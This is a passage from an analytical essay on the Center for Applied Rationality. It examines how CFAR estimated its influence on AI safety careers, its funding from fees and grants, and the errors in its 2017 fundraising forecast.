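The interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This wording was clever because people like to be agreeable, and the agreeable answer is that their other self would be doing fine, which gives CFAR less credit. Staff then asked how replaceable each person was, and how large a donation their employer would have wanted in place of hiring them. Staff judged that for 13 of the 22 people, the increase in expected impact was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective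 altruist organisation. CFAR had included 12 of the 22 mainly for work it expected them to do later.

The profiles are private, but CFAR had published similar case studies that January. One is about Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student at UCLA who had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems when he attended MSFP in 2015. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a research post in combinatorics. After the program he committed to MIRI, finished the doctorate in five months and joined that December. He later did most of the work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Nate Soares considered this MIRI's most important result in five years. Garrabrant guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined MIRI about half a year later, though he might have taken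 the other post.

On that account, CFAR gained MIRI six months of an excellent researcher's work, plus some chance of the rest of his time there, which is valuable but much less than his whole career. Patrick LaVictoire, another MIRI researcher, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions. Taken at face value, his guess means CFAR should get credit for 0.3 of a researcher, whereas a count of changed careers would include him as one.

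### How much was CFAR's doing?

All 12 of the profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for 8 of them it was already a major focus. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. The program still changed some plans, including those of Garrabrant, who was already working on MIRI's problems. But this background suggests that CFAR mostly helped people move faster and more steadily in a direction they were already going. This kind of effect is easy to overestimate, because nobody can observe how they would have progressed without CFAR.

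CFAR had less evidence that it had improved how people think about AI, which was harder to observe than career changes. It had designed the September 2016 CML program mainly to make machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI, but a year later it had difficulty assessing how well the program had worked.

CFAR staff decided who met the criteria. Donors could not check their judgements because the profiles contained personal details and staff had assessed people privately, as a hiring committee would. One reader asked whether CFAR required more than a person's own word to count them as "affected". The report describes the questions staff considered, including what percentage of the credit CFAR deserved, but gives no cut-off.

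CFAR itself pointed out that the method also misses harm. Someone who would have done valuable work, but who now does something less useful because of CFAR, would not appear among its highest-impact alumni. CFAR also noted that the method leaves out people who never attended a workshop but might have benefited from the culture around it.

A comparison with rejected applicants would have helped with several of these problems. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 such programs, proposes comparing people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, using publicly available outcomes such as whether a person now works in the field. The two groups should be about equally promising, so the program would probably be the cause of any large difference later. None of the 17 programs had published data on a comparison group. CFAR was therefore no worse than its successors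 in this respect, and it was more open than most about response rates and caveats, though it had thought of surveying rejected applicants as early as 2015.

### The figures of 2019

Two years later, CFAR started with the AI alignment field instead of its own alumni. It counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended "a workshop of some sort", and CFAR believed that workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of their careers.

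This is the most useful figure CFAR produced, because it is a share of a group that matters. The count of 38 measures how far CFAR's workshops reached into a small field, although some researchers may have attended after they had the job. CFAR's causal claim covers the 15, who make up 23% of the researchers. That count depends on the same kind of judgement as before, and CFAR conceded that neither its staff nor its participants were much good at predicting what would have happened without it. CFAR also guessed that about half its impact had nothing to do with career changes, and admitted that the evidence for that half was harder to interpret.

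CFAR said that more detail on its estimates for the AIRCS workshops was "coming soon" in a document called *2019 Impact Data*, but that document does not seem to have appeared.

In that month's question session, a reader worried that CFAR was accumulating private insights instead of a public record that others could check and build on. A staff member replied that a good number of AI safety scientists did produce such public knowledge and gave CFAR some credit for their doing so. This evidence again relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

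The closest thing to an outside check on CFAR's influence was a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reported which of 34 organisations, writings and groups the respondents thought had most increased their impact. CFAR was in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, level with or above the leaders on some measures and below them on others. The answers were still self-reported, but CFAR did not collect them, and most of the influences described dated from 2015 to 2018. As Rose acknowledged, nearly all the respondents were success stories, so the survey would miss anyone whom CFAR had put off entirely. Even these respondents tended to complain more about organisations associated with rationalist ideas than about the others.

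## How was CFAR funded, and did its forecasts hold?

CFAR's money came from workshop fees, donations and grants, and over these years it came to depend much more on the grants. At the end of 2013, it had a balance of minus $30,000 and had borrowed money to pay its staff.

### From fees to grants

In 2014, CFAR's nine workshops earned $435,000 and cost $210,000, not counting staff time. The remaining $225,000 covered a little under half of CFAR's basic running costs, which were about $42,000 a month. The technology companies Dropbox and Quixey, together with MIRI, paid SPARC's $62,000 in non-staff costs.

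The next year CFAR ran only four mainline workshops. Each made about $31,000, slightly more than before, but together they brought in $107,000 less than the year before. Donations covered a bit over half of CFAR's basic costs, and the rest came from workshop profits and MIRI's payment for the first MSFP. CFAR had recently failed to hire at least three people it wanted because it could not afford their salaries.

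According to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a general grant of $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016 and a second one of $1 million in January 2018. Per year, each grant roughly equaled CFAR's basic running costs in 2014. Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.2 million for SPARC and ESPR between 2016 and 2018.

| Year | Income | Spending | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | Minus $30,000 at the end of the year |
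| 2014 | $435,000 from nine workshops, plus donations | About $840,000 | Several months of reserves |
| 2015 | $123,000 net from four workshops, plus donations and MIRI's payment | Basic costs of $40,000 to $44,000 a month | Expected to end the year about $30,000 down without new income |
| 2016 | First general grant from Open Philanthropy | No annual review | – |
| 2017 | $759,829 from the winter fundraiser, which ran into January | About $1.7 million, inferred from the 2018 budget | – |
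| 2018 | About $2.2 million | About $2.6 million, some 40% of it on a venue | – |
| 2019 | About $1.5 million by 1 December | About $1.4 million by 1 November | About 12 months of reserves, counting expected grants |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from a CFAR financial overview that excludes SPARC, ESPR and LessWrong because they raised and managed their own money. Half of the 2018 income came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk. In 2019, grants made up 84% of income and workshops 16%.

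At the end of 2025, CFAR said that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Its fees also depended partly on its reputation among effective altruists. Many of the paying participants were effective altruists, who were less reluctant to pay $3,900 because they saw it as an altruistic expense.

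### The plan to live off workshops

In December 2015, CFAR told donors that one more push could make it largely or even entirely self-supporting in 2016. It planned to hire a sales manager and hoped to add about 1,000 alumni that year, nearly ten times its usual intake. It added 167 and continued to rely on donors.

CFAR had warned that the plan depended on finding an excellent salesperson and that growth would otherwise be much slower. It also stopped pursuing the plan in the same way. In its grant proposal, CFAR told Open Philanthropy that without a grant, its executives would spend significant time selling workshop seats. With one, they would work on basics such as up-to-date accounts, a clean donor database and published measures of impact. CFAR expected to reach about 80% of these milestones with the grant and 15% without it. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of six partly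 because CFAR found another source of money and had less need to sell seats.

CFAR was late with at least one of the milestones. It had promised to publish its metrics within a year of the grant, but the impact report came out 17 months after July 2016.

### Selling seats or giving them away

A mainline workshop made a profit of around $30,000, while most special programs were free because CFAR wanted the strongest candidates whether or not they could pay. Donors or the profits from mainline workshops had to cover the cost of these programs. In a comment on the 2017 retrospective, Salamon wrote that the amount of good CFAR did seemed to increase almost linearly with the number of free programs it could run, and that this number depended more or less linearly on donations.

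One reader found it strange that CFAR planned fewer mainline workshops when people would pay $4,000 to attend, and thought it should sell as many as it could. They argued that most of a startup's value comes years later, and that a business selling workshops can grow more easily than one that depends on donations. Teaching rationality to many people might therefore be worth more in the long run, even if each AI safety participant had more impact.

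Another commenter used to agree but had come to think that chasing profit would distort CFAR's work, much as pressure to publish distorts science. The commenter argued that CFAR would face the self-help industry's pressure to market constantly and seek rich clients, such as companies wanting seminars, instead of the people it would be most valuable to teach. The first reader answered that relying on donations also limits how much an organisation can raise, and that "full independence comes from having a lot of money".

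Donations had a distorting effect too. In CFAR's 2025 account, Salamon says she used to judge which participants most deserved her attention mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, and by whether they were likely to donate, organise alumni or spread the group's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with unfamiliar skills who might have broadened CFAR's thinking. The commenter was probably right about the pressures of selling, but giving seats away did not free CFAR from similar pressures.

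### The appeal of December 2017

CFAR made its most detailed forecast when it asked for money to expand the free programs. Pete Michaud, then executive director, set out CFAR's ideal schedule for 2018, which depended on buying a permanent venue. It had 27 events:

- 2 mainline workshops
- 1 AISFP
- 7 WAISS workshops
- 9 advanced workshops for alumni
- 3 workshops on modelling existential risk or similar subjects
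- 3 pilot programs
- 1 alumni reunion
- 1 instructor training series

The plan would cost about $1.2 million, roughly 30% less than CFAR's 2017 budget. Michaud hoped for an institutional grant of at least $400,000 and $60,000 in workshop profits, and asked individual donors for the remaining $740,000. He predicted that the plan would increase CFAR's impact by 275%.

The calculation begins with the finding that special programs had about 3.3 times as much impact per participant as mainline workshops, a ratio CFAR got by rating how much it had changed its alumni's expected impact. If a mainline workshop counts as 1, the average event is worth:

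- in 2017, with 20% special programs: 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 1.46
- in the ideal 2018, with 89% special programs: 0.11 + 0.89 × 3.3 = 3.05

Michaud used 3.02 for the second figure, a trivial difference, and divided it by 1.46 to get 2.07. CFAR would also run 16 programs for newcomers, up from 12, and he took this to mean 33% more participants. Multiplying 2.07 by 1.33 gives 2.75.

That is 2.75 times as much impact, or 175% more, so Michaud's "275% more" is wrong. He also told donors at the start of the appeal that he was comparing 2018 with CFAR's average year, but the calculation uses 2017, CFAR's fullest year up to then.

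Michaud made another error when he compared the ideal plan with a fallback. If CFAR raised only as much as in the previous winter, it would be $340,000 short and would have to run about nine mainline workshops to pay for about 11 special programs. With the same weights, the fallback scores 9 + 11 × 3.3 = 45.3 and the ideal plan 3 + 24 × 3.3 = 82.2, so the fallback has 55% of the ideal plan's impact. He concluded that the ideal plan would deliver 45% more impact, but going from 55 to 100 is an increase of 82%.

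This mistake understated the plan's impact, but Michaud also understated how much more donors would have to give. He wrote that CFAR needed to raise 28% more than the year before. But a $340,000 shortfall on a $740,000 target means the previous fundraiser had brought in about $400,000, so donors would have to give 85% more. The 28% seems to be the shortfall as a share of the total budget. Michaud offered donors 45% more impact for 28% more money, when his own figures implied 82% more impact for 85% more in donations.

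### How much the ratio could bear

Michaud's use of the 3.3 ratio matters more than the arithmetic errors. The ratio came from AI-focused programs such as AISFP and WAISS, but Michaud applied it to 24 of the 27 planned events, only eight of which were AISFP or WAISS.

The estimate depends heavily on this, as a recalculation (not CFAR's) shows. If those eight events are each worth 3.3 and the other 19 are each worth only as much as a mainline workshop, the average event is worth (19 + 8 × 3.3) ÷ 27, or 1.68, about 15% more than in 2017. With Michaud's 33% more participants, total impact would rise by 53% instead of 175%.

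This may undervalue the nine alumni workshops. CFAR said that in its data, going further into the material strongly predicted more impact, which is a reason to rate these workshops above an introductory course. But people who return for more workshops are probably keener and better placed to have an impact to start with, so some of that pattern would exist even if the extra teaching had no effect.

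Michaud admitted in a footnote that he had mixed proven programs with unproven ones, and called the result "a little fudgey". He found that valuing the unproven ones at 3 instead of 3.3 barely changed the gain, but that is a very small change to test. CFAR had no measurements for these programs, so a value of 1 or 1.5 was also possible and would have changed the forecast a great deal.

He was more careful about diminishing returns. The seventh WAISS workshop of the year might attract weaker candidates than the first, but CFAR would also get better at running the workshops, and the best candidates were hard to identify in advance. He treated these effects as cancelling out, and suggested that anyone who disagreed could multiply the estimate by about 0.8, which would lower it from 2.75 to 2.2.

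### What happened in 2018 and 2019

According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR announced on 10 January 2018 that the fundraiser had passed its target, and Open Philanthropy made its second general grant to CFAR the same month. BERI gave $800,000 for the down payment on a building in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. The venue was running by August 2018 after a few months of renovation, according to CFAR's *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity’s future*, an index of its updates.

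There is little sign that the forecast expansion happened. In December 2019, CFAR reported that its total number of workshop-days had stayed roughly constant for three years. The number of participants could still have increased if CFAR had filled more places at each event. But CFAR does not seem to have published a count of newcomers for 2018 to compare with the roughly 366 that Michaud's figures imply, or a new impact estimate on the 2017 scale. The forecast of 2.75 times the impact is therefore unconfirmed, and the flat number of workshop-days makes it look unlikely.

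CFAR did not do more overall, but its work shifted further towards AI safety, as Michaud had proposed. This shift came mainly through the AIRCS workshops, which his schedule had not mentioned.

CFAR also did not become cheaper to run. Apart from buying and renovating the venue, it spent around $1.6 million in 2018, when it had planned to spend $1.2 million. It had the venue for only part of that year, but in 2019 it had the venue throughout and still spent $1.4 million in ten months. CFAR said the venue saved money and staff time on each workshop, but that could apply only to workshops held there, and 23% of the workshop-days in those two years were in Europe.

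The venue has been a significant net expense since 2020, because CFAR has run fewer programs there and had few bookings. For 2026, CFAR expected the venue to cost about $285,000 and earn about $200,000 from outside groups. After counting savings on its own events, CFAR expected a net cost of $20,000 to $50,000. It estimated that selling the building would pay for a few years of its now much smaller operations.

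### Staff and reserves

Michaud had called the lack of a venue CFAR's biggest bottleneck. Two years later, CFAR was short of staff instead. It had considerably fewer employees than in 2017 and 2018, and said it could fairly easily run more workshops if it had more staff. Its employees spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly every waking hour. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left, five said burnout was a substantial reason. CFAR was considering three-month sprints separated by month-long sabbaticals.

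When a reader suggested hiring more operations staff, a former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in 2018 replied that the problem had little to do with operations. Another commenter thought frequent burnout usually pointed to a problem with an organisation's culture, which hiring more people would not fix. Salamon later supported this view, recalling that many staff worked more than 60 hours a week and made sacrifices for CFAR. She has since made all its instructors very part-time.

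CFAR also reported that it had investigated its mistakes involving Brent, an alumnus accused of serious harm, and had then changed its hiring, admissions and conduct policies to make similar mistakes less likely.

In December 2019, CFAR reported $1.4 million in reserves, enough for about 12 months at its expected spending of $115,000 a month. It normally aimed for 18 months. Only $650,000 of the reserves was cash, which would last less than six months. The rest depended on grants CFAR expected to receive and money MIRI owed it for workshops.

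CFAR had also skipped its public fundraiser in 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR. The fund's Oliver Habryka explained that the money would help CFAR avoid major cuts after the missed fundraiser. The next fundraiser, in the winter of 2019–20, raised $225,552, which beat the $200,000 target but was far below the $650,000 stretch goal and less than a third of what CFAR had raised two years earlier.

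Open Philanthropy had decided to stop its general support. It made a final grant of $375,000 in February 2020, meant to provide about a year of operating support, though by itself it would have covered little more than three months of CFAR's expected spending. In its note on the grant, Open Philanthropy gave no reason for stopping, but said it was mainly interested in the workshops because they brought people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It hoped this would lead some very promising people to more valuable careers. Other donors partly replaced this funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given CFAR $260,000 in 2019, had provided more than $1.6 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum (2020).

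CFAR had expected 2020 to be much like the previous two years, with a similar mix of workshops. Then the pandemic stopped large gatherings, and by June the whole organisation was on sabbatical.
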